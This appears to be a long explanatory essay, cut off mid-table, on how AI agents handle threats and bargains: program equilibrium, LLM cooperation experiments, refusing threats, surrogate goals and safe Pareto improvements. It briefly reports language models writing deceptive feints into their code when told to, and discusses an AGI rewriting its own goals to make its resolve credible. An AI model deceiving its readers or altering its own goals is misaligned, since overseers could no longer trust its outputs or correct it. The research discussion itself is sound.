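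Language models can do some of this reading. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to read the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84 percent with every name in the code scrambled. That is good for a 2025 model, but an agent that misreads one contract in eight would still be easy to exploit. When the researchers told models to deceive when doing so was advantageous, some of the models' programs contained feints meant to mislead a reader.

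### Revealing a secret only to a counterpart that is bound

Tennenholtz's version of program equilibrium assumes that both sides know the payoffs. In many real disputes, bargaining breaks down because one side knows something the other does not. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the idea to these cases by letting an agent make both its actions and its disclosures conditional.

Their main example is a dispute over territory, illustrated here with added numbers. The territory is worth 100, and a war would cost each country 10. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it expects 70 or 20 from fighting. Country 1 thinks there is a one in five chance that the army is strong. It can offer 70, which Country 2 will always accept, and keep 30. Or it can offer 20, which Country 2 will accept only if its army is weak. Country 1 then keeps 80 if the army is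 weak and expects 10 from a war if it is strong, for an average of 66. It therefore offers 20, and war follows whenever Country 2 is strong.

Country 2 could try to prevent this by inviting inspectors to see its army, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. If Country 1 launched a surprise attack on the weak site, it would gain 15 and Country 2 would lose 30. If it attacked the other site, it would lose 25. Country 1 would therefore attack only if it knew which site was weak. A strong Country 2 that let the inspectors in would be offered 70 and then lose 30 in the attack, leaving it with 40. It prefers to keep its secret and fight, which gives it 70.

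A conditional device lets Country 2 admit the inspectors only if Country 1's device already commits Country 1 not to attack and to accept a given split. If the army turns out to be strong, they could agree on 80 for Country 2 and 20 for Country 1. Each would then get 10 more than it expects from war.

The main theorem generalizes this. The payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and "interim individually rational," meaning that each player, knowing his own secret but not the others', expects at least as much as he could secure if the others did their best to keep his payoff low. To reach a given outcome, every player submits a device that discloses his information to players with matching devices and carries out his part of the plan. If one player submits something else, the others punish him. They must also withhold their information from him, because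 the punishment may work only while he is uncertain.

Earlier theory without verifiable disclosure also required that no player could gain by lying about his secret, which ruled out some efficient outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this requirement because they assume that nobody can fake a disclosure. They also assume that the players start with the same beliefs about how likely each secret is and share a trustworthy source of randomness, and that each device can respond to the others.

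A version that uses simulation instead of matching devices is slightly less secure. If ε is 0.01, a player could gain by cheating, but by no more than about 2 percent of the game's largest payoff.

Neither AI systems nor human institutions met these assumptions when DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote. An agent would have to show that the code it shares is the code that controls it, and sharing that code could give away the secret. They suggest placing copies of both agents in a sealed box, where the copies could inspect each other and send out only what the devices allow. Such control matters because an attacker could otherwise act on anything he can infer, as in Mattsson and colleagues' examples, where a helpful adviser harmed a defender.

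### Contracts between language-model agents

Experiments suggest that enforceable agreements benefit AI agents that pursue only their own interests. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games like the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them to maximize their own points. They scored the results from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Arrangement | Average score |
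|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator with a published plan, to whom players can delegate | 0.70 |
| Enforceable contracts for payments between players | 0.80 |

The models wrote the contracts and mediators' plans and voted on which to use. Binding agreements did better on average than the prospect of meeting again, although the models gained unequally from contracts. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

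Wyse and colleagues tested promises in a board game where players often need each other's colored chips to reach a goal. Players could promise to pay for a partner's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises, and they broke 32 percent of them. Contracts that paid automatically for particular squares raised the players' joint reward from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where only one player could finish alone, contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68 percent and did not significantly change the stronger player's.

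The form of the contract strongly affected the results. On boards where both players needed help, contracts in ordinary language cut the share of games that both players finished from 61 to 46 percent, apparently because the models relied on the contract and stopped making other trades. Contracts for sharing points were often lopsided when one player was stronger. Wyse and colleagues tested each model only against a copy of itself, so the results may not carry over to agents from rival firms. Both studies measured the value of promises between willing partners, and neither tested whether the power to make them attracts extortion.

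### Weighing threats against deals

The choice between keeping and giving up the power to promise depends partly on how many threats and deals an agent can expect. Suppose that being visibly unable to promise would block every threat, each of which would otherwise cost the agent 40. It would also block every deal, each worth 30. With T threats and D deals, giving up the power pays only if

40T > 30D,

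or T > 0.75D. The threats would have to number more than three quarters of the deals. An agent with 100 deals and 60 threats gains 3,000 and loses 2,400, so it should keep the power. With 80 threats it would lose 3,200 and do better without.

In practice, the inability to promise blocks only some threats and some deals. An extortionist who wants a single cash payment needs no promise from his target, and a customer can buy bread without making one. If a fraction *a* of threats and a fraction *b* of deals depend on a promise, the threshold becomes *T* > 0.75*D* × *b*/*a*.

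| Threats that need a promise | Deals that need a promise | Threats per 100 deals needed for incapacity to pay |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | More than 75 |
| All | Half | More than 37.5 |
| Half | All | More than 150 |
| A quarter | All | More than 300 |

The secret ballot easily passes this test, because honest voters have almost no use for an enforceable promise about how they will vote. Bob's business probably fails it, because loans, leases and supply contracts all require promises, and most firms receive far more orders than threats.

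However, the number of threats an agent receives can depend on whether it is able to promise. An agent that has never been able to promise may have received few threats for that reason. If so, its record would make the power to promise look safer than it is.

### The same power in a threatener's hands

If every agent becomes better at binding itself, extortionists do too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" for this reason, but also notes that it generally strengthens the agent that has it. The theory behind that second point covers agents that commit before the other side moves. It does not guarantee that the ability helps a target if the target can commit only after the extortionist has.

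Tennenholtz's second theorem makes the problem precise. It is a "folk theorem," which shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. Programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least his threat point, the most he can get when the others try to keep his payoff as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat point is 1. Two programs could agree that Player 1 always cooperates while Player 2 cooperates only 60 percent of the time, which would give Player 1 an average of 1.2 and Player 2 an average of 2.4. Player 1 has no reason to submit a different program, because Player 2's program would respond by defecting and leave him with at most 1.

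Extortion can be a program equilibrium too. In the extortion game from the first section, a target that refuses a committed threat loses 100. If the extortionist's program punishes any program that doesn't pay 90, the target's best reply is a program that pays 90. The target is in this position because it can read the extortionist's program. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) proves a related result for games in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. Letting the first player simulate the second player's strategy beforehand creates no new equilibrium that is better for both. The second player can adopt a policy that treats every move but one harshly and gives the first player only his guaranteed minimum for the remaining move.

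Some fair outcomes are possible only if agents have the power to threaten as well as the power to promise. Schelling shows this with a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two players he calls North and East. The numerical version below differs from the earlier table only in that East gets −1 instead of 1 when both defect.

| | East cooperates | East defects |
|---|---|---|
| North cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
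| North defects | 3, 0 | 1, −1 |

North always does better by defecting, and East then prefers to cooperate and get 0, so North gets 3. East can get 2 for each of them by committing to copy whatever North does. This commitment combines a promise to cooperate if North cooperates with a threat to defect if North defects, even though East would then get less than 0. If East made only the threat, North would expect East to defect even if North cooperated, so North would defect and get 1 instead of 0. If East made only the promise, North would defect and get 3 instead of 2.

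Defenders of the power to promise reply that a program can treat different counterparts differently. Bob's agent could run a program that keeps every supply contract it signs but refuses any demand backed by a threat of harm that the other side would otherwise have no reason to inflict. If Alice's agent read this program before committing, it would see that a threat could only cost her money. Bob's program and her agent's decision not to threaten would then also form an equilibrium. Courts similarly enforce contracts signed freely but not those signed at gunpoint.

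The folk theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria will occur. An extortionist can also write a conditional program that punishes targets whose programs refuse, and the two programs may clash. Agents could add terms for renegotiating when their demands conflict, but both sides would have to accept those terms.

The conditional program also has to deter most threats to be worth using. Suppose it deters 80 percent of the threats the agent would otherwise receive, extortionists carry out the rest, and the agent loses 100 each time. The agent then loses an average of 20 per original threat, and giving up the power to promise is worthwhile only if those original threats would outnumber deals by more than three to two. If the program deterred only half of them, the average loss would be 50, and the agent would do better to pay 40 every time.

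## The case for hearing threats and refusing them

An agent can receive every message and still be a poor target if extortionists know that it does not reward threats. Bob's agent would read Alice's message about the advertisements, refuse to leave the market, and go on signing leases and supply contracts. It could also warn Bob that the advertisements might be coming, which an agent that never saw the message could not do. But once Alice has committed herself to the threat, refusing leaves Bob worse off than complying. Defenders of refusal must therefore explain why a sensible agent would still refuse, and why Alice would expect it to.

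### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

In the extortion game, a target that has received a committed threat loses 40 by paying and 100 by refusing, so paying looks better. Suppose instead that the target chooses a policy in advance and the extortionist can predict it. If the policy is to pay, the extortionist makes the threat and the target loses 40. If the policy is to refuse, he would lose 10 by making a threat and gain nothing, so he makes none and the target loses nothing. The target doesn't lose 100 under either policy.

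An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning the facts it now faces. If a threat arrives, the agent refuses, because refusing was part of the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with an AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher can predict the AI's behavior perfectly from its source code and has written a virus that would cost him and the AI at least $150 million each. After its release, only a $100 million payment from the AI within a day can stop the virus. The researcher will release it only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

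Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, an agent picks the action with the best effects from now on. Once the virus is out, that action is to pay, and the researcher releases the virus because he foresees this. Yet Soares and Fallenstein point out that, under the same theory, anyone building the AI should build one that refuses.

An AI that could rewrite itself might take this advice, but perhaps too late. Suppose the researcher copied its original code before it could rewrite itself, and now predicts its behavior from the copy. A causal reasoner treats the copy's choices as beyond its influence. If it expects the copy to pay, it expects the researcher to release the virus whatever it does, so committing to refuse would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. On some assumptions, it would pay $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser. Soares and Fallenstein would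 rather have an agent reason that the copy runs the same procedure and so will reach the same decision. Such an agent adopts the policy of refusing, and the researcher, predicting this, does not release the virus.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) develops this reasoning into a general theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in someone else's prediction. In one example, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens a disclosure that would cost both sides $1 million. Refusing is the better policy if the blackmailer mistakes refusers for payers less than one time in a thousand, and paying is better above that rate. With an error probability of 0.0009, for instance, a refuser would lose $900 on average and a payer $1,000. The paper leaves open how an agent should work out which parts of the world depend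 on its procedure, and calls this perhaps the theory's largest unsolved problem.

The extortion game leaves more room for mistakes. If a share *e* of extortionists would make the threat whatever the target's policy, a refuser loses 100*e* on average and a payer loses 40, so refusing is better as long as *e* is below 0.4. If extortionists demanded 90 from a target they knew would pay, refusing would be better as long as *e* was below 0.9. Paying may also encourage other people to try extortion, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes.

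### Resolve instead of inability

The philosopher Pruss (2015) objects that an agent able to adopt a policy of refusing can also drop it, and is better off doing so once the blackmail has arrived. The philosopher Schwarz makes a related point about a different puzzle involving prediction. He accepts that a rational agent might bind itself in advance, but says that it would later be blindly executing a plan rather than making a rational decision.

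Defenders of updateless reasoning disagree with Schwarz about what counts as a rational decision, but the extortionist only needs to know whether the target will refuse.

It is harder to find out whether an agent will refuse a threat than to check for an incapacity. A robber can learn from a sign on a truck that the driver has no key. An agent that plans to refuse still has the money and, once threatened, a strong reason to hand it over, so the extortionist has to predict whether it will give in. Schelling's obstinate negotiator has an advantage here because he really cannot change his mind. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) accordingly treats adopting a decision theory as a commitment, which an agent must make credible like any other.

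DiGiovanni also describes how an agent that cannot yet prove its policy might use incapacity as a temporary substitute. The agent could close its information channel until the proof is ready, so that nobody can gain by committing to high demands in the meantime. This is risky because the other side may do the same.

An AI might also make its resolve easier to believe by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an artificial general intelligence that publicly changes its goals so that giving in to blackmail is very bad for it. In the extortion game, if paying the 40 carried an extra loss of more than 60 for the target, it would prefer to refuse even after a committed threat. It would still have the money and could spend it on anything else.

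### Giving in some of the time

A target that always refuses loses the full 100 whenever an extortionist misjudges it. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin (2024) proposes that the target give in as often as it can without making threats profitable. He takes the idea from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used the ultimatum game to explain it in a work of fiction.

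In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who accepts anything invites offers of $1, while one who rejects everything below $5 encourages fair offers but earns nothing when an offer is unfair.

Yudkowsky's responder always accepts $5. If the proposer offers $4, keeping $6 for himself, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 he would get by making a fair offer. The responder accepts $1 with a probability just under 5/9. He averages about $3.33 from offers of $4 and $0.56 from offers of $1.

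The same method works for threats. If the target in the extortion game complies 15 percent of the time, the extortionist gains 6 on average from compliance and loses 8.5 from refusals, for a net loss of 2.5. An extortionist who knows this makes no threat. If an extortionist threatens anyway, the target loses 91 on average, compared with 40 if it always complied and 100 if it never did.

In general, let G be what the other player gains if the target gives in, c what he loses if it refuses, and F what he would have got by behaving fairly. The target can give in with any probability below

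(F + c)/(G + c).

| Situation | F | G | c | Limit on giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion game | 0 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Extortion game with a cheaper threat | 0 | 40 | 1 | 2.4% |
| Stock-market virus ($ millions) | 0 | 100 | 150 | 60% |
| Ultimatum game, offer of $1 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 56% |
| Ultimatum game, offer of $4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 83% |
| Samin's version of Chicken | 2 | 5 | 100 | 97% |

In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who faces a committed opponent can swerve 97 percent of the time and crash the other 3 percent. The opponent then averages 1.85, less than the 2 he could have averaged by agreeing to a coin toss over who swerves. This rule protects a target far less when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat.

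The more often a target gives in, the less an extortionist has to overestimate its compliance before a threat seems worthwhile. Suppose the target complies 15 percent of the time but the extortionist believes the figure is 25 percent. He expects to gain 2.5, so he makes the threat, and the target loses 91 on average. If the target never complied, he would have to overestimate its compliance by more than 20 points to expect a gain.

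The target can also misjudge the extortionist's payoffs. If it thinks he would lose 10 by carrying out the threat, but he would actually lose only 1, complying 15 percent of the time gives him an average profit of 5.15. Samin therefore advises a target that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs never to give in.

Repeated offers cause further trouble. A reader of Samin's post pointed out that a proposer who could try again after a rejection might open with a very unfair offer. If he offered $1 and then $5, he would average about $7.20 against a responder who applied the rule to each offer. Samin suggests rejecting the early offers, explaining the policy, and applying the probabilities only to the final offer. But a seller may come back with a better price for an honest reason, such as another deal falling through, and the buyer often can't tell whether this has happened.

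Samin's rule also lacks a formal foundation. When a reader asked for a version of the theory from which the rule could be derived, another reader recalled that Yudkowsky had called this an open problem.

### Telling threats from hard offers

A policy of refusing threats is useful only if the agent can recognize one. Samin's readers raised the case of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The owner should not ignore this, because the bank would rather have the house than an unpaid loan. Samin agrees, and says that tenants should pay their rent for a similar reason, since a landlord evicts a tenant who does not pay in order to let the home to someone who will.

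This test depends on what the other side would do if it had no hope of influencing the target, which is not always clear. A bank might lose money by repossessing a particular house but do it anyway so that other borrowers keep paying. The owner faces a harm that the bank would inflict only to influence other borrowers, yet treating the bank's warning as extortion would make ordinary lending difficult.

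Hard bargaining raises the problem even when the supplier does nothing more than refuse to trade. Suppose a supplier can make a part for 20, the part is worth 100 to a buyer, and the supplier commits to accepting no less than 90. Compared with no deal, the buyer gains 10, so this is an offer. But if the buyer compares it with a price of 60, which he thinks is fair, the commitment looks like a threat, because the supplier would still profit at 60 and has committed to walking away to get another 30.

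Samin's rule avoids having to classify the demand, but it still requires a fair price. If that price is 60, the supplier would gain 40 at the fair price and 70 at 90, so the buyer should accept 90 with a probability just under 4/7, or 57 percent. If the supplier sincerely believes that 80 is fair and asks for that, the buyer accepts just under two thirds of the time. Otherwise, they lose a trade worth 80 between them, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

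The baseline can depend on moral expectations as well as prices. A contributor to *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, an online discussion, argues that selling food to a starving family is extortion if the seller ought to give it away. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* raises a similar difficulty for an AI that has changed its goals to make blackmail unrewarding. The AI might still want to pay some enemies to become allies, and it is not straightforward to write a rule that allows those payments but forbids paying blackmailers.

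An agent that defines threats too broadly will refuse profitable deals, and one that defines them too narrowly will pay extortionists who present their demands as prices. Refusal therefore loses part of its advantage over incapacity when threats and offers are hard to tell apart, since an agent gains little from being able to hear an offer it mistakes for a threat.

### Threateners who commit anyway

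A driver swerves to avoid a boulder because nothing he does could deter it. One of Samin's readers argued that this gives an extortionist a reason to become as much like a boulder as possible. Another suggested sending a subordinate with no authority to negotiate, as companies do when they have customer-service staff who cannot grant an angry customer's request.

Samin replies that an agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for one that somebody created to make it swerve. A reader's comment on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence, gives the reason: refusing to swerve punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even though only the rock is left by then. Extortionists could not pass as natural rocks for long, because if most rocks turned out to be former extortionists, targets would learn to suspect all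 rocks.

The post's author, however, found a gap in his own defense of refusal. A target could make an exception for an extortionist who committed himself without considering whether targets would yield to such extortionists. The exception could not have encouraged him to commit, and yielding would save the target 60 in the extortion game. But it would reward whoever committed with the least thought, which could restart the commitment race that refusal was meant to end.

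Some threateners also benefit from carrying out a threat that failed. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that doing so makes later threats more credible and can win respect in a group such as the mafia. If the extortionist expected punishing a refusal to bring him 15 from future victims, he would gain 5 overall, and even a target that never paid would be worth threatening. *Factors of extortion scenarios* guesses that such signaling usually hurts the threatener but calls this far from clear. One of Samin's readers similarly argues that the state gains from punishing one offender because others are watching, so a person who ignored the law on principle would just go to prison.

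### The same theory, different procedures

Refusal deters an extortionist who adjusts to the target's policy. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, asks why the target should expect the extortionist to adjust when the target has declined to do so. A target wants to refuse regardless of what the extortionist has committed to, because otherwise he could gain by committing. An extortionist can want to make his threat regardless of the target's policy for the same reason.

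Suppose an extortionist thinks that 30 percent of targets will pay someone who visibly ignores their policies, and that none will pay someone who checks first. He then expects to gain 5 by ignoring policies and nothing by checking. The target thinks that 90 percent of extortionists check first, so it expects to lose 10 by refusing and 40 by paying. Each has chosen the best policy given its beliefs, but if they meet, the extortionist loses 10 and the target loses 100. DiGiovanni concludes that two updateless agents are essentially back in a game of Chicken, unable to see each other's moves. *The Commitment Races problem* likewise compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once.

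Some defenders answer that highly capable agents will reason alike, so an agent that chooses a fair policy can expect its counterpart to choose one too. DiGiovanni replies that agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure. A decision theory specifies what to maximize and how to evaluate options, while a procedure also includes how the agent models the situation, which evidence it notices and what shortcuts it takes when it cannot calculate everything. Two agents that endorse the same theory may differ on all of these, in which case one agent's choice is little evidence of the other's. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, so what worked for one would have failed for the other.

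Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, traces the difficulty to the beliefs updateless agents start with. Yudkowsky responded that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, since it can learn anything and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the agent must still decide in advance which information its actions will depend on. Letting them depend on an opponent's commitment helps avoid a clash but also gives the opponent a way to exploit the agent. Agents with different starting beliefs will resolve this trade-off differently.

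Another defender of refusal argued in the same discussion that choosing a decision theory is a strategic move. An agent that always yields to a committed opponent gives others a reason to commit and to advertise that they have. The defender concluded that the agent should go straight in Chicken often enough that the opponent would have done better to coordinate. Soto answered that the opponent could use the same method to punish any idea of fairness too far from the opponent's own.

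Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. Soto compares it to the board game Go, where making a program stronger helps it beat a human but doesn't help it beat a copy of itself. More capable agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) discusses two further defenses. The first is that agents will learn to predict each other from past behavior, but much of that behavior may come from lower-stakes disputes, and an agent's beliefs may have changed since. The second is that a rational agent can predict other rational agents by examining its own reasoning. *Taboo “equilibrium”* describes it as more realistic that rational agents fall into several clusters, with accurate prediction of this kind only within each cluster. If so, refusal should work best between close copies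 of the same system and less reliably between agents trained differently by rival companies.

These critics object to how confidently some defenders treat refusal as a complete solution. None of them argues that clashes are inevitable. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and Soto grants that practical measures might nearly eliminate the problem.

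## The case for redirecting threats with surrogate goals

A target that refuses threats still suffers the full harm when an extortionist wrongly expects it to give in and carries out the threat. A surrogate goal is meant to spare the principal this harm by giving extortionists something harmless to threaten instead. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the center in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

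Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes an agent who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so an extortionist can threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across ever exists. The extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, because she would hate the sphere to exist, but if she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive.

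Bob could do the same with his software agent. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making such an agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on advertisements against Bob. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the same $100 she would have spent on advertisements, but Bob's business is unharmed. The agent can still read every message and sign every contract.

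### What has to hold

The surrogate threat has to be about as easy for Alice to carry out as the original one. If burning money were harder for her than buying advertisements, she would still threaten to buy advertisements. If it were much easier, Bob's agent would become a more attractive target. Baumann calls a surrogate goal "threatener-neutral" if it leaves threats exactly as attractive as before. He advises against making them less attractive, because threateners might punish an agent for adopting such a goal by harming what it originally cared about.

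The agent also has to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it would have given in to the original. If it took threats to burn money less seriously, Alice would go back to making threats about advertisements.

Finally, Alice has to believe all this. Pretending to have a surrogate goal would work only until she saw through it. An agent that really has one would want to keep it secret, because anyone who learns about it can use it for extortion. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. If Alice doesn't believe the announcement, she threatens Bob's business as before, and the agent responds as before, so Bob is no worse off.

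The surrogate goal should also hardly affect the agent's behavior when nobody is making threats. Caring about platinum spheres of that size meets this condition because they are so rare. The agent could instead object only to spheres that somebody makes to carry out a threat, but it would then have to tell threats from ordinary trade, which is also the main practical difficulty for agents that refuse threats.

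### What the principal saves

Suppose a target in the extortion game complies with 70 percent of threats and the extortionist carries out the rest. Each cell gives the payoff to the target's principal, then the payoff to the extortionist.

| | Original threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies (70%) | −40, +40 | −40, +40 |
| Target refuses (30%) | −100, −10 | 0, −10 |
| Average | −58, +25 | −28, +25 |

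The principal's average loss falls from 58 to 28, and the extortionist still gains 25, so he has no reason to object to the surrogate goal, threaten more often or ask for more. The agent still complies 70 percent of the time because, by its own goals, a surrogate threat that is carried out is as bad as the original.

Always refusing would bring the average loss below 28 only if fewer than 28 percent of extortionists would still make the threat.

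An agent can also combine the two defenses. If a target that complies 15 percent of the time also had a surrogate goal, its principal would lose an average of 6 when an extortionist misjudged the target and threatened it, compared with 91 without the surrogate goal. The remaining loss would come entirely from the times the target paid.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal changes how one side instructs its agent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalizes the idea to changes that several principals make together. In its main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each parliament leaves the decision to a commission. Each commission chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. The cells give the row country's payoff first.

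| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is always better than not raising one, because a country with an army can invade a country without one. Both commissions therefore raise armies, which leaves the four cells at the top left. These form a game much like Chicken. If both make demands, the result is war and a payoff of −3 for each country.

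The parliaments can instead forbid their commissions to raise armies and reward them according to a different table.

| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These rewards match the top left of the original table, so the commissions face the same choice as before. But if both now demand the desert, only the commissions treat the clash as a disaster. The countries get 1 each, because neither has an army to fight with.

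Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition makes this precise. Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game that the principals tell their representatives to play. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the representatives reach in Γ, and let **u** give the principals' true payoffs. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for every principal. The principals may have no idea what Π(Γ) will be. They need to know only that, whatever it is, the new game leaves none of them worse off.

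To establish this, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how representatives play:

- They never choose an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and removing such actions from a game does not change how they play it.
- They play equivalent games in equivalent ways. Two games are equivalent, or isomorphic, if they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs.

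The first assumption implies that the commissions play the original game as if it had only the top left cells. The second implies that they would both demand the desert in the new game exactly when they would have gone to war in the original. Every other outcome keeps its value, so the new instructions help if the commissions might have gone to war and otherwise change nothing. If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would follow one time in 16, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

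The second assumption can fail when the names of the options affect how people play. Schelling showed that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, and renaming the options can change which one stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a description of the game should include any such context.

Each parliament's instructions must also depend on the other's. If one country gave up its army unconditionally, the other could invade. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional instructions can form a program equilibrium if the original game would have given each side at least its threat point.

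The countries could avoid war more simply by tossing a coin for the desert, but they may not both see this as an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that in Chicken, each player may expect the other to swerve, in which case neither would give up a likely win for an even chance. Even players who don't expect to win have a reason to claim that they do. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require a player who would have won to settle for less.

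Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments between the players can often provide a partial substitute for conflict in games that have no harmless one. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver a payoff of −9. The drivers write down their moves and bind themselves to the real actions and payments that an agreed table assigns to each pair of moves. If both write "dare," they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. The agreement improves the other outcomes or leaves them unchanged. Some risk of a crash has to remain, because otherwise daring would be more attractive than in the original game and the drivers might play differently.

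### Renegotiating after bargaining fails

Principals who can submit programs can also let bargaining finish and replace the outcome only if it is bad for everyone. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate this with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting between their principals, which happens only if both assistants choose the same slot.

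| Assistants' choices | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each principal thinks the other will probably submit a program that gives in to a firm demand. Each then submits a program that always insists on its principal's favorite meeting time, and no meeting takes place. The programs can read each other's code, but this doesn't help because both ignore what they read.

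A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default, which it plays if the other side's program doesn't renegotiate. If the other program does, it computes what the two defaults would do against each other. If that result is inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would be better for at least one side and worse for neither, it proposes such an outcome. If both programs propose the same outcome, they carry it out. If not, they keep the default result. Here, both might propose slot 3, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

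DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding renegotiation in this way is a safe Pareto improvement whatever the defaults are. They also prove that each player can expect to do at least as well with a renegotiation program as without one. This second result assumes each player is certain that the other will not punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate, but it does not assume that the players' strategies are in equilibrium or that their beliefs are accurate.

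The programs still have to propose the same improvement. If one proposes slot 1 and the other slot 2, they get no improvement. This is called the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve it by having each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. The set can depend on the other program's code. If the two sets overlap, an agreed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

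Their main theorem is that, under similar assumptions about punishment, players are willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so each player is guaranteed at least 1. A player can safely offer this much because the other side gains nothing by holding out. If the second assistant holds out and they fall back on slot 3, its principal gets 1, the same as he would have got from slot 1.

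The guarantee can leave much of the loss in place. Slot 3 is worth 2 in total, while slots 1 and 2 are worth 4. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that no higher floor is possible in general, because players with certain beliefs will not agree to anything better. In the game of Chicken in the first section, each driver would be sure of at least −1, the payoff from swerving alone, instead of −10 from a crash. In the extortion game, the same floor would limit the target's loss to 40, the amount it loses by paying.

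The theorem also assumes that players know one another's payoffs, read one another's code exactly and submit their programs independently. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni reported unpublished work suggesting that the argument may hold even when programs aren't submitted independently, but said this needed a more careful check. He also acknowledged a flaw in the published program. It offers its fallback to any program that renegotiates, however aggressively, so an opponent risks little by bargaining harder. Offering the fallback only to programs that don't exploit it appears to fix this, though he had not yet confirmed it formally.

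### When only the threatener knows which threat is cheaper

Bob may not know what each threat would cost Alice. The advertisements might damage her reputation, or she might already have a contract with an advertising agency. If the advertisements are secretly cheaper for her, she will threaten Bob's business despite the surrogate goal.

Bob can respond by choosing a surrogate threat that would on average hurt Alice less to carry out, so that she will usually prefer it even when her private information favors the original threat. But this also improves her bargaining position. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this by letting the threatener's payoff from carrying out each threat vary independently around its average, with a standard deviation of 1. The table applies his formulas to a surrogate threat whose average payoff to the threatener is 0 to 3 units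 higher than the original's. The last column gives the extra amount the target can expect to concede if the threat is fully credible.

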